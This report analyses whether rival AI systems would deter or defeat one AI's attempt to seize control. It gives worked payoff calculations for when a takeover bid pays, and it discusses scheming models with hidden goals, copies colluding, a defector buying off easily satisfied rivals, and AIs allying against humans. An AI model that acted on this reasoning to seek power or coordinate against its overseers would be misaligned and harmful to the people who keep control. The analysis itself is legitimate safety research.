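# Whether rival AI systems would stop one that tries to seize control

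## The argument and the conditions it depends on

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain power over people that people cannot take back. Much early writing on the subject pictured one system so far ahead of everything else that nothing could oppose it, a situation researchers call a singleton. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts that picture with a world in which many AI systems hold varying but roughly equal power for a long time. In that world, a system that tried to take over would have to deal with other AI systems as well as people. Some writers think takeover by any one system is unlikely because the others would resist, since they have different goals and do well enough under present arrangements.

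In this report, a bid for control is an attempt by one AI system to gain lasting power over everyone else, against the rules it operates under. An AI-run company that wins a whole market through lawful trade is not making a bid for control. The system that makes the bid is the defector, and its rivals are the other AI systems of a comparable kind, whatever their goals. The existing order is the set of laws, property, contracts and institutions under which AI systems and people now get what they want.

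Rivals might defeat a bid after it starts. They might also prevent it by deterrence, which means making a bid worth less to the defector than leaving things as they are. Suppose the defector thinks it would win with probability *p*. Call the value of winning *W*, counted after the damage of the fight, the value of losing *L*, and the value of carrying on under the existing order *S*. Deterrence holds when

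*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* < *S*.

Resistance by rivals lowers *p*, destruction lowers *W*, punishment lowers *L*, and a comfortable place in the existing order raises *S*. All four are the defector's own estimates, so a system that badly overestimates its chances may attack even when its rivals are certain to defeat it. Deterrence would have failed in that case, although the rivals would still stop the attempt.

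### Why rivals might resist

Much of the argument's appeal comes from a comparison made in the online debate about AI risk. A cat-food company stops making cat food and stages a military coup, so that it can own all the world's resources and make as much cat food as it likes. Its competitors keep testing new flavours and take its customers, while governments and police forces, which specialise in preventing coups and start with more resources, move against it. A misaligned AI firm (one whose goals are not those its makers or customers wanted) would likewise face every other AI firm in the world, and governments with their own AI and an interest in keeping property rights.

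The argument doesn't require any AI system to have good values. Theft and killing destroy more than the thief or killer gains, so even selfish parties benefit from a system that suppresses both. This is a large part of why the argument appeals to people who doubt that anyone can reliably give AI systems good values.

But in this comparison, the police do more than competitors to stop a company from seizing power. Losing customers to competitors is a slow punishment, and a company that had taken control would no longer need customers. The coup fails because a stronger body already exists whose whole job is to stop coups. Rival AI systems have their own work to do and resemble that body only loosely, so the argument has to explain why they would take on that job.

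Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of a book on voluntary cooperation, argues that people pursue their goals through the existing framework and have invested in it, so "if a process threatens entrenched interests, they will oppose that process." The chapter applies the same reasoning to artificial players. An entity that is small compared with the whole, among others with different goals, benefits from a framework that lets it draw on their efforts, so it has an interest in upholding that framework. The chapter's model is the United States Constitution, which set institutions with conflicting goals against one another and gave each limited powers.

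The chapter's line about entrenched interests, however, comes from a passage on the danger of war. Anyone who believes that another party will soon be able to take over the world has a reason to destroy that party first, even if the belief is false. So the readiness to resist that deters an attempt to seize control can also start a conflict when no one was planning an attempt. According to the chapter, the shared expectation of voluntary dealing can also collapse once one entity has grown so large that the rest of the world is not much bigger.

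Albert Wenger, a venture capitalist, reached a similar conclusion from nuclear strategy in Continuations' *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (2025). (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) Wenger was answering Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal for a Manhattan Project to build such a system. Wenger argues that once American bomb secrets leaked to the Soviet Union, starting a nuclear war became suicidal for either country. Many superintelligences might deter one another in the same way, since each would see that the others may "go on the offensive and destroy it" if it tries to dominate. Wenger expects such systems to "stay dark", gathering enough resources to pursue their goals but too few to attract attention. This could work even if the systems were not friendly to people. Wenger concedes that they might instead gang up on humanity, and calls the idea only "somewhat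 reassuring".

Resisters may also have the easier task. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that competitors need only enough capability to counteract a bid for control, which usually takes less time to acquire than the capability to dominate. Nearly seven years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 and the first atomic explosion in July 1945, and even then the United States did not gain control of the world. I would give this argument limited weight, because the timing of nuclear development in the 1940s is weak evidence about the gaps between AI systems, and Wu's definition of multi-AI competition already assumes that no system can destroy or control the others.

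Policy partly determines the size of a rival's stake. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in the *Virginia Law Review*, propose giving AI systems rights to hold property, make contracts and bring tort claims (suits for harm done to them). With those rights, AI systems and humans could make many small trades that benefit both, and the expected gains from future trade would make peace a better strategy than attack. Salib and Goldstein write about conflict between AI systems and humans, but the mechanism also applies to conflict among AI systems because it raises *S*, the value of leaving things as they are.

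Executives of AI companies have put forward looser versions of the argument. The Foresight Institute chapter quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expects that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He compares these AIs to a human majority that is mostly good, so his version assumes they have good values, which the cat-food comparison does not. In an August 2026 manifesto, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that people and institutions with competing interests "naturally check and balance each other", and recommended superintelligence for everyone. The newsletter Platformer objected that this turns AI safety into a question of who holds power, when it is still unclear whether anyone can control the systems.

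### The main replies

Holden Karnofsky addressed the "balance of power" objection on the blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky argues that a balance among companies and governments doesn't help if AI systems collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against them: "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans." That total could be large. Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year.

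Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compare AI systems to dragons that people try to enslave. However slowly the dragons grow up, they write, one day "they will all look at each other and nod and then roast you." In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the book's online supplement, they say AI systems might coordinate in ways humans could not, by inspecting one another's minds for honesty or jointly building a successor that serves all their goals.

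Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reject the dragons as evidence of anything because dragons do not exist. They argue that AI will improve gradually. They describe a long continuum between a powerless agent and one that can easily take over the world, and they place Microsoft somewhere in the middle because it is hard to switch off but cannot conquer anyone. While AI systems are in that middle range, developers can observe and correct problems, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. This is an argument that people can make the dragons safe while they grow. It does not rely on rivals, and it leaves open whether mature dragons with different goals would nod.

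Karnofsky asks what would happen if AI systems coordinated to overthrow humanity, and expressly sets aside whether they would. Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons for expecting coordination, but they also call it "a hard call" whether a single dominant AI will emerge, and they allow that several might enforce property rights among themselves. They also argue, in *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, that a thousand systems with a thousand strange goals do not help people unless some of those systems want people to flourish. That could be true even if rivals would stop a lone defector, so an advocate of the argument needs to show both that a bid for control would fail and that people would be safe afterwards.

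### An example with five systems

A numerical example shows how much the argument depends on which systems join the fight. Suppose five AI systems hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent of usable power, meaning the computing, money, weapons and influence a system could use in a conflict. Each system's share of everything worth having currently equals its share of power. The system with 30 percent considers trying to seize control. If there is a fight, each side's probability of winning equals its share of the power committed to it. The fight destroys a tenth of the prize, and the losers get nothing.

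If all four rivals fight, the defector wins with probability 0.30, and the bid is worth 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27. This is less than the 0.30 it already has, so it does not make the bid. If the system with 20 percent stays out, the power committed falls to 80 percent of the total and the defector's chance of winning rises to 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375. The bid is then worth 0.375 × 0.9, or about 0.34, which is more than the defector already has.

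If the systems that stay out hold a share *b* of all power, the bid is worth 0.30 × 0.9 / (1 − *b*), which exceeds 0.30 when *b* is greater than 0.1. The defector is indifferent if only the smallest system stays out, but the bid pays if any other rival does. In general, under these assumptions, a bid pays when the share of power held by the systems that stay out is larger than the share of the prize that the fight would destroy. Wenger's nuclear analogy is an extreme case. If a fight would destroy nearly everything, deterrence survives even when most rivals stay out.

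That result doesn't depend on the defector's size, which seems odd given the Foresight Institute's warning about very large entities. This follows from assuming that each side's chance of winning is proportional to its power. If chances were instead proportional to the square of each side's power, a moderate lead in power would bring a bigger lead in chances. A defector with 30 percent of the power against a united 70 percent would then win only about 16 percent of the time. One with 60 percent against 40 percent would win about 69 percent of the time, and its bid would be worth 0.62, more than the 0.60 it already holds, so united resistance would no longer deter it.

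### What has to be true

The example assumes that there are four separate rivals, that each has something to lose, and that they will fight an attempt to seize control. It also leaves people out. The argument protects people only if the following conditions hold, at least for rivals with enough combined power to make such an attempt not worth making.

1. The systems have distinct goals. Copies of one scheming model may share a goal and have no reason to resist each other, in which case five systems on paper are fewer in practice.
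2. Each rival has a stake worth defending, so that it expects to do worse under the defector than under the existing order.
3. Given that stake, the rival chooses to oppose the defector. It could also join the side it expects to win, or stand aside.
4. It is willing to pay its part of the cost of resisting, even though it would benefit from a victory that others paid for.
5. The defector cannot offer it a better bargain. Systems with different goals might, for instance, ally against humans and divide the proceeds, as *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* contends.
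6. The rivals get enough warning to act and have enough combined strength to win, and for deterrence the defector has to expect as much beforehand.
7. The result protects people. AI systems could defeat a defector, restore property rights among themselves and leave humans out of them.

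## How many distinct goals there are among deployed AI systems

Each leading AI company trains a small number of models and runs each one as a very large number of copies. Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves, so they all have whatever goal training produced. If that goal is to bring about some state of the world, no copy has a reason to stop another from bringing it about. Counting copies, as in Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million, can therefore overstate how many systems might resist a bid for control.

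Counting products is not much better, because a shop's help desk, a coding tool and a trading program may come from three companies and run on one base model. In a report on Chinese AI, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already widely use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, and that much of this use is hard to track. Outsiders often can't tell which products share a base model.

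### Whether copies would side with each other

A critic of the cat-food comparison replied that future AI systems might be instances of a few scheming models, which behave as their developers want while secretly pursuing something else. Firms and markets keep their members in check because those members want different things, and that would stop working if most of them were copies of one schemer. For example, two instances of a system that wants only paperclips don't care which of them survives to make the paperclips.

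Whether two copies of an AI system share a goal depends on whether the goal refers to the system that has it. If both copies want there to be as many paperclips as possible, they want the same outcome. If each wants a high score for itself, their interests conflict even though their weights are identical. Identical weights are therefore good evidence of a shared goal, but they don't guarantee one.

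The comparison allows for such alliances, which people also form. For example, a clique may get into hiring positions at a company, hire only its own sort and take the company over. The proposed remedy is to tag the correlated models and exclude them from the economy. On this view, tagging would be easy because moderately coordinated schemers would scheme early and often. Tagging a model family seems feasible, but tagging the schemers is harder because the most dangerous ones are patient enough to do nothing suspicious until they can win. And if a suspect family already did a third of a country's office work, excluding it before it had done anything wrong would be very expensive.

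### Wording, mistakes and values

Two models can be similar in their wording, their mistakes, the values they express when asked, or their ultimate goals. Researchers have measured wording and mistakes well, and expressed values to some extent. The argument about whether rivals would stop a takeover depends on ultimate goals, which no experiment yet measures directly.

The best-known result on wording comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, chose 100, and had 25 models each answer every request 50 times. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers paired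 at random. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models, asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, produced the same sentence word for word.

Random pairs of answers are a weak comparison, because answers to the same request share a topic and format anyway. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter comparison, with pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20 and 32 percent of those pairs also passed the 0.8 mark that had served as a sign of convergence. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained. Neither study collected human answers to the same requests, so they don't show how much more varied people's answers would be. This hardly matters for the question of rivals, because AI systems that give similar answers could still fight over resources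 such as a data centre.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of a common origin. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the models agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they had neither in common.

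In one unusual case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer picked the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Comparing wrong answers in this way could help with the tagging proposal, because it can point to undisclosed links between models.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, ruled out two simple explanations for such agreement. Accurate models agree partly because both are right, so Goel and colleagues measured only the agreement beyond chance:

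κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A similarity of zero means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. The comparison paired each of 130 models only with models of similar ability from other developers, so that similarity between a model and its descendants would not inflate the result. Similarity still rose with ability, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

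Two papers from 2026 find the same pattern in narrow subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* questioned four separately built model families about 300 writing systems and found that all four erred in almost the same directions.

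Correlated mistakes don't show that AI systems share a goal, since systems with opposing goals can hold the same false beliefs. An experiment in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) shows how much similarity in mistakes can differ from similarity in goals. When copies of one model made forecasts separately, their errors correlated at 0.68 on average. In simulated markets, researchers told some agents to bet against the truth, and the errors of honest and malicious agents then correlated at −0.33. Correlated mistakes also matter to the argument because rivals with different goals may all fall for the same trick.

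Stated values come closer to goals. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described 500 outcomes and had 23 models choose between pairs of them, showing each pair in both orders to cancel out any bias toward the first option. They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices, giving every outcome a score so that the model usually chose the higher-scoring outcome in a pair. Models that did better on a standard knowledge test had more similar utility functions.

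In their results, GPT-4o valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. This sounds like a goal that could divide copies, though "its own" might mean the copy or the whole model. Many models also moderately preferred outcomes in which AI systems similar to themselves multiply, which would encourage copies to side with each other.

Newer studies find even closer agreement. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten frontier models responded to 3,000 real-world dilemmas, and the values behind their choices correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) places most frontier models near one archetype at the extreme edge of the range of human values, where people's most socially approved answers lie.

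Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for disagreements among AI models and found many. They randomly paired 3,307 values that Claude models express in ordinary use, then had AI models write more than 300,000 requests in which serving one value meant giving up some of another. One request asked for a paragraph assuring a company's board, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing would halve its IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Zhang and colleagues rated how strongly each answer favoured each value, using a scale written by Claude 4 Opus, one of the twelve models. At least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on over 70,000. Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility, while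 Gemini tended to prioritise emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok tended to prioritise efficiency.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The near-perfect correlations are between models' overall profiles on ten broad values, and two profiles can match even when many individual decisions differ. Zhang and colleagues studied individual decisions in cases chosen as likely to cause conflict, so the rate of disagreement they found would not apply to everyday use. The leading models seem to agree on which broad values matter, but each developer's models settle conflicts between those values in a recognisable way.

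Stated preferences are weak evidence of a model's ultimate goals. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models chose the outcome they had ranked highest in just over 60 percent of open-ended questions, so stated preferences had some connection with choices. But in *Knowing But Not Doing*, the values that models claimed correlated at only 0.32 with the values in their choices, compared with 0.41 for people. A scheming model's answers would be even weaker evidence, since it would give whatever answers its training had rewarded. If all developers reward similar answers, a questionnaire can't show whether ten models share one hidden goal or each have a different one. What a model does when something is at stake, such as whether it reports a peer that cheats, would be better evidence.

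Identical values can also produce opposed goals. Two models that each put loyalty to their own developer first would answer a questionnaire the same way but take opposite sides if their developers fought. Likewise, if every developer relied on the same flawed training method, all their systems might end up misaligned, but possibly with different goals.

### What pushes goals together

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping training data causes the convergence they found. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* offers the same explanation for shared mistakes, since its four model families have almost nothing in common except training on web text. Similar training methods may also contribute, which would fit the stronger trend that Goel and colleagues found in instruction-following models.

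Distillation links companies more directly. A developer sends a stronger model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models. According to the advisory, Moonshot trained Kimi-K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5, and MiniMax used both Claude and Gemini models to improve its M2. If so, a buyer who added Kimi-K3 to Claude Fable 5 would not have got a fully independent second system.

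The House Homeland Security Committee also concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. TechRadar reported that the Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations. The advisory isn't reliable in every detail. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models, although R1 came out months before either. Still, the agencies name particular source models for several companies, so different companies' models shouldn't be treated as independent by default.

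It is much less clear whether distillation transfers goals as well as skills. The advisory mostly lists skills: reasoning, mathematics, coding and acting as an agent. A student model that learns to code from another model's answers may also pick up some of the teacher's habits of judgement, but its own developer then trains it further, which may change those habits.

Traits may also pass between models through data that has nothing to do with those traits. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiments. Researchers told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a student model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes became fond of cats. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and other experiments found it in small open-weight models. If goals spread this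 way, a developer who filtered out every suspicious sentence could still pass another company's hidden goal to its own model. But the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. A fondness for cats that comes from a prompt is also very different from an ultimate goal.

### What pushes goals apart

Base models differ in ways that later training does not remove. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, 2026) examines ten reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and so shape what it learns to prefer. Reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured words about agency (roughly, achievement and independence), while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about communion (warmth and connection). The difference persisted when the fine-tuning process and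 preference data were identical. This is some evidence for lasting diversity between model families. It also suggests that two companies that fine-tune the same base model for different purposes may leave its original leanings in place.

Developers also write different specifications, documents that describe how a model should behave and guide its training. This may partly explain the differences between companies that Zhang and colleagues found. But five OpenAI models, all trained to follow OpenAI's specification, disagreed strongly with one another in some 26,000 scenarios, often because the document was ambiguous or contradicted itself. Some of the variety among today's models is therefore unintended, and clearer specifications would reduce it. Developers could also give their systems different goals on purpose.

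Even copies of the same model act on different instructions from users and businesses. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's stated preferences and values changed far more with the setting in which it was deployed than with the wording of the question or the order of the options. The paper describes a model's preferences as a "context-indexed family of stances". If these stated preferences reflect real goals, a copy at a bank and a copy at a hospital have different goals and might resist each other. But a schemer would also adopt whatever priorities its job called for, so copies that state different preferences could still share a hidden goal and cooperate.

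Model families are a better unit for counting potential rivals than copies or products. Copies of one model should count as one system unless there is evidence that each copy has goals about itself in particular. Models that share a base or learned heavily from each other's outputs fall in between, and current evidence does not establish how much their goals overlap.

### An effective number of systems

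A simple calculation turns these judgements into a number. Add up the squares of all the systems' shares of usable power, and divide 1 by the total:

*N* = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²).

Five systems of equal size give an *N* of 5. Unequal sizes give less, because a system with very little power adds very little to the count. In the five-system example, the squares of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 add up to 0.225, so *N*, the reciprocal of that sum, is 4.4. If the two largest systems share a goal, they count as one system with 55 percent of the power. The squares then add up to 0.375, and *N* falls to 2.7. Counting each copy of a system separately can make the same world look far more diverse. If every percentage point of power were split among a million equal copies, *N* would be 100 million.

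Let *z* be the degree to which two systems' goals overlap, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Each pair then adds 2 × *z* × the product of their shares to the sum of squares. If the two largest systems overlap by half, this adds 2 × 0.5 × 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075. The sum becomes 0.30, and *N* is 1 / 0.30, or about 3.3.

When *k* systems have equal shares and every pair overlaps to the same degree *z*, the formula simplifies to

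*N* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*z*).

Researchers use the same expression for forecasters, with the correlation between their errors in place of *z*. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* reports a correlation of 0.68, at which ten copies of a model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between different models, at which three models are equivalent to about 1.2 (the paper gives 1.3).

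It would be a mistake to use these correlations in the five-system example. Setting *z* to 0.77 for every pair would give an *N* of about 1.2, but that would be the number of independent sources of error among the five systems. Nobody has a comparable estimate for goals, so any value of *z* in a calculation about resistance is a judgement, and it makes sense to try several.

The result also depends on what one counts. Schaeffer and colleagues applied a related measure to the metaphors for time that 15 models produced. The effective number of metaphors was 6.2 when they counted every comparison in every answer, and 1.9 when they kept only the answers based on a single metaphor. About four in five answers used a river under both counts, so they read the effective number together with the share of the most common metaphor.

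Which systems share a goal with the defector matters even more for a bid for control. In the version of the example where each side's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its power and a fight destroys a tenth of the prize, a lone defector with 30 percent of the power would be deterred even if the system with 25 percent stayed out. Its bid would be worth 0.28, less than the 0.30 it already holds. If those two systems share a goal and act together, their bid against the other three is worth 0.54, barely less than the 0.55 they already hold. If the smallest system then stays out, the bid is worth 0.64 and the pair is no longer deterred.

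If the four rivals instead share a goal that the defector does not, *N* is only 1.7. That is lower than when the two largest systems are allied, yet the defector has very little chance because it faces a united 70 percent. The four would be a greater danger to people than the defector, since by the same arithmetic a bid by them would be worth 0.76, more than the 0.70 they hold.

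## What each system would lose if another took control

Systems with different goals have a reason to fight only if one would lose from the other's victory. When one system tries to seize control, a rival's stake is how much better off it would be, judged by its own goals, if the attempt failed than if it succeeded. Working out that stake requires knowing what the rival gets now, what it would get if the attempt succeeded, what it would have left after a fight that defeated the attempt, and how far ahead it cares about outcomes.

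If everything worth having in the five-system example totals 100 points, the system with 20 percent of the power gets 20 points now. If another system's bid for control fails, the fight destroys a tenth of that and the system keeps 18 points, or more if the winners divide up the defector's share. If the bid succeeds, the system gets nothing. Its stake in stopping the bid is therefore at least 18 points. It still might not fight, since it may hope that others will stop the bid without its help.

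A system that cares little about the future can have almost nothing at stake in a slow takeover. Suppose the defector would need two years to take those 20 points away. If the system cares about each year 95 percent as much as the year before, about 90 percent of everything it values lies beyond those two years and is at risk. If it cares about each year only 10 percent as much as the year before, just 1 percent is at risk.

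The defector's own calculation needs one more term than the inequality for deterrence given earlier. In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She thinks her chances are about even. Success would mean life on the run under a new identity, failure might mean arrest, and she may be quite happy in her job. She may also dislike lying and stealing, whatever they bring her, and Carlsmith calls this inhibition. If *I* is the weight a system gives to avoiding what a bid would require of it, deterrence holds when

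*pW* + (1 − *p*)*L* − *I* < *S*.

Carlsmith thinks that writers on AI takeover have tended to neglect most of these terms because they pictured a system that could take over easily and in many ways. Such a system can ignore *L*, since it won't fail, and can probably find a route that doesn't conflict with its inhibitions, so it will seize control if *W* is even slightly better than *S*. When other powerful systems make success uncertain, the size of every term matters.

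### Trade and law as an alternative to a bid

One side of the online debate about AI risk argues that a misaligned system would usually do better through trade and law than by seizing control. A system that wanted only paperclips could take a job and buy them with its wages, which would be extremely high if it were extremely capable. A bid for control could fail or be discovered early, and each ally the system recruited would make discovery more likely. Stealing from people would gain it little once it was far richer than they were, and would weaken the property rights that protect it from other AI systems. It would also need those rights later, when newer systems had made it obsolete. Similarly, societies don't confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, partly because younger people would wonder whether they were next. This argument assumes that no system is vastly more powerful than everyone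 else combined.

Critics reply that such a system would obey the law only until it could safely stop. Until then it would gather money and trust, as an honest system would, so its conduct would give no warning. The high wages are also uncertain. If a developer can train a competing system cheaply, competition will push wages down, and a poorly paid system has less to lose.

Suppose that, in the five-system example, each side's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its power, and the system with 30 percent grows lawfully while its rivals stay united. A bid for control becomes worthwhile once the system has about 56.5 percent of the power. It stops being worthwhile above about 88.5 percent, because the little its rivals have left doesn't justify the damage and the risk. So the case for trade holds below and above this range, but the critics' worry applies within it. The range is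 wide, and a successful law-abiding system would have to pass through it.

The wastefulness of war also doesn't guarantee peace. Two parties can share what a war would have destroyed only if they can judge each other's strength and believe each other's promises. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that both conditions are especially likely to fail between AI and humans, in part because AI capabilities are hard to measure. AI systems might judge each other better than people can judge them, but nobody has shown that they would.

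### Goals that ask for little

Whether a system would consider trying to seize control depends first on its goals. In Carlsmith's account, it has to care about some outcome in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. Someone with ten minutes left to finish a piece of code might benefit from hacking into more computers but wouldn't have time. A myopic goal, one that concerns only the near future or the present task, usually doesn't meet this condition. A long-term goal does, but it may still be satiable, meaning that limited resources would satisfy it fully or almost fully.

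Many goals lie between satiable and insatiable, because each further gain matters less than the last. Suppose the defector values resources by their square root, so that four times as much is worth only twice as much to it. In the original version of the example, where chances are proportional to power, the bid was worth 0.34 if the system with 20 percent stayed out, more than the 0.30 the defector already had. With square-root values, the defector's current share is worth √0.30 = 0.55 and the bid is worth 0.375 × √0.9 = 0.36, so the defector would do better not to try. Resisters with a combined 22 percent of the power would now be enough to deter it, so the system with 25 percent could do so alone.

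The same change also deters the system that grows lawfully. If it values resources by their square root, a bid for control is not worth making at any size, although the system is nearly indifferent when it holds around 82 percent of the power.

Thornley and MacAskill, in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), propose that developers train AI systems to have values of this kind. They recommend the formula

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−α*w*),

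where *w* is the system's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly further money stops mattering. The value can approach 1 but never exceed it, however rich the system becomes. With α at 0.01, a system that gives itself a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe values the attempt at about 0.5. It would rather have a promise of $394, even if it thought there was only a 51 percent chance that anyone would pay. A system that valued every dollar equally would want more than half the universe. The $394 is a present value, equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day, and a system with α ten thousand times smaller would still settle for about $1,000 a day.

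It is hard to give a system such values and to know that it has them. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training on gambles below $1,000 and testing on gambles of up to $100,000, and they describe their first experiments as encouraging. But control of the world is worth vastly more than $100,000, and nobody can safely test a system by offering it a real chance to take over. A system that already had ambitious goals might also pretend to be cautious throughout training.

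Developers could instead look for things that their systems already want and that are easy to provide. Alex Mallen makes this case in Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), where the main example is a system that wants a high score on its task. The developer would give it a high score unless it caught the system undermining human control. Suppose this gives the system 99 percent of what it could possibly get, and it is 90 percent sure that the developer will keep the arrangement going. It would then seize control only if it thought its chance of success was above 0.99 × 0.90, or about 89 percent. Mallen also warns that if a tenth of the system's motivation is ambition, satisfying the other nine tenths leaves ambition to drive its behavior, though the fear of losing its high score would still make it more careful.

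Yudkowsky and Soares don't think this kind of satisfaction would last. In *Can the AI be satisfied*, from their book's online supplement, they compare a person's wish for oxygen, which is satiable, with the wish to make the world better, which isn't. Someone with both wishes is insatiable overall. An AI system with many goals would be insatiable too if it had even one that it hadn't fully met, couldn't be certain of having met, or wanted to defend until the end of time. Even a system that only wanted one car to be red could use the universe's resources to make sure nobody ever painted it blue.

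Yudkowsky and Soares are right that one insatiable goal makes the whole set insatiable, but the strength of that goal matters too. Suppose 5 points give the defector 99 percent of what it wants, and the last 1 percent builds up evenly from there to 100 points. The 30 points it already has are worth 0.993 to it, and control of the 90 points left after a fight would be worth 0.999, so it would attack only if it were more than 99 percent sure of winning. The superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind may well be that sure, in which case even a weak insatiable goal is enough to make it attack. A system facing rivals of similar strength would almost never be that sure.

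### Why contented systems make weak rivals

The traits that keep an easily satisfied system from trying to seize control also give it less reason to resist another system's attempt. This is a concern when one ambitious system operates among several easily satisfied ones. If all of them were easily satisfied, none would try to take over.

| Goal | When it would favour making a bid | When it would favour resisting one |
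|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible, for ever | Whenever the odds are good enough | Usually, since the defector would use the resources for something else |
| One factory kept running for ever | To protect the factory | If the defector threatens the factory |
| The highest possible profit this quarter | If control would pay within the quarter | If the bid would cut this quarter's profit |
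| A high score on the present task | If the system could seize control of the scoring before the task ends | If resisting earns a better score |

If the system with 20 percent has the factory, it needs 5 of its 20 points and has no use for the other 15. The defector could promise it 5 points for staying out of the fight. If the system believes the promise, it expects to lose nothing when the defector wins, so its stake is zero.

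The rival doesn't even have to trust the defector very much. If it fights, its side wins with a probability of 70 percent and it keeps its factory, but it loses everything if the defector wins. If it stays out, the other three resisters win with a probability of 62.5 percent and leave it enough to run the factory. In the remaining 37.5 percent of cases it has to rely on the promise. Let *q* be the probability that the defector would keep its word. Staying out is better when

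0.625 + 0.375*q* > 0.70,

which is true whenever *q* is above 0.2. A promise with only a slightly better than one-in-five chance of being honest is enough to keep the rival neutral.

The defector would have to promise far more to a rival that wants as much as possible. Suppose the winners divide what is left in proportion to their power. Fighting is then worth 0.70 × 90 × 20/70 = 18 points to this rival. To match that, the defector would have to promise it 18 points, and the rival would have to believe the promise completely. The defector would then have a 37.5 percent chance of keeping 72 points, which is worth 27, less than the 30 it already has. In this example the defector attacks because one of its rivals would settle for 5 points, which makes the bid worth about 32.

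The contented rival would be better off still if the defector expected it to fight, because then the defector wouldn't try to seize control and the factory would be safe. But the defector can work out that the rival would rather stay out once fighting began, so it wouldn't believe a threat to resist. The resisters could change this by leaving nothing to systems that stayed out. Staying out would then be worth at most 0.375 to the rival, and it would fight even if it trusted the defector completely.

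Mallen expects ambitious AI systems to exploit contented ones. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) covers systems that mainly want to do well in training and evaluations. One ambitious copy could promise the others high scores in return for help. They would probably believe it as long as a takeover looked feasible, because the winner would give up almost nothing by keeping the promise.

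Thornley and MacAskill reply that developers would usually win a competition for trust, because they can build a record of paying, whereas any message from an outsider might be a test. A risk-averse system will prefer what it considers a 51 percent chance of $394 from its developer to what it considers a 50 percent chance of the whole universe from an outsider. This is a good reply if the system can accept only one offer. But a rival that stands aside can collect from whichever side wins, unless its developer pays only systems that resist.

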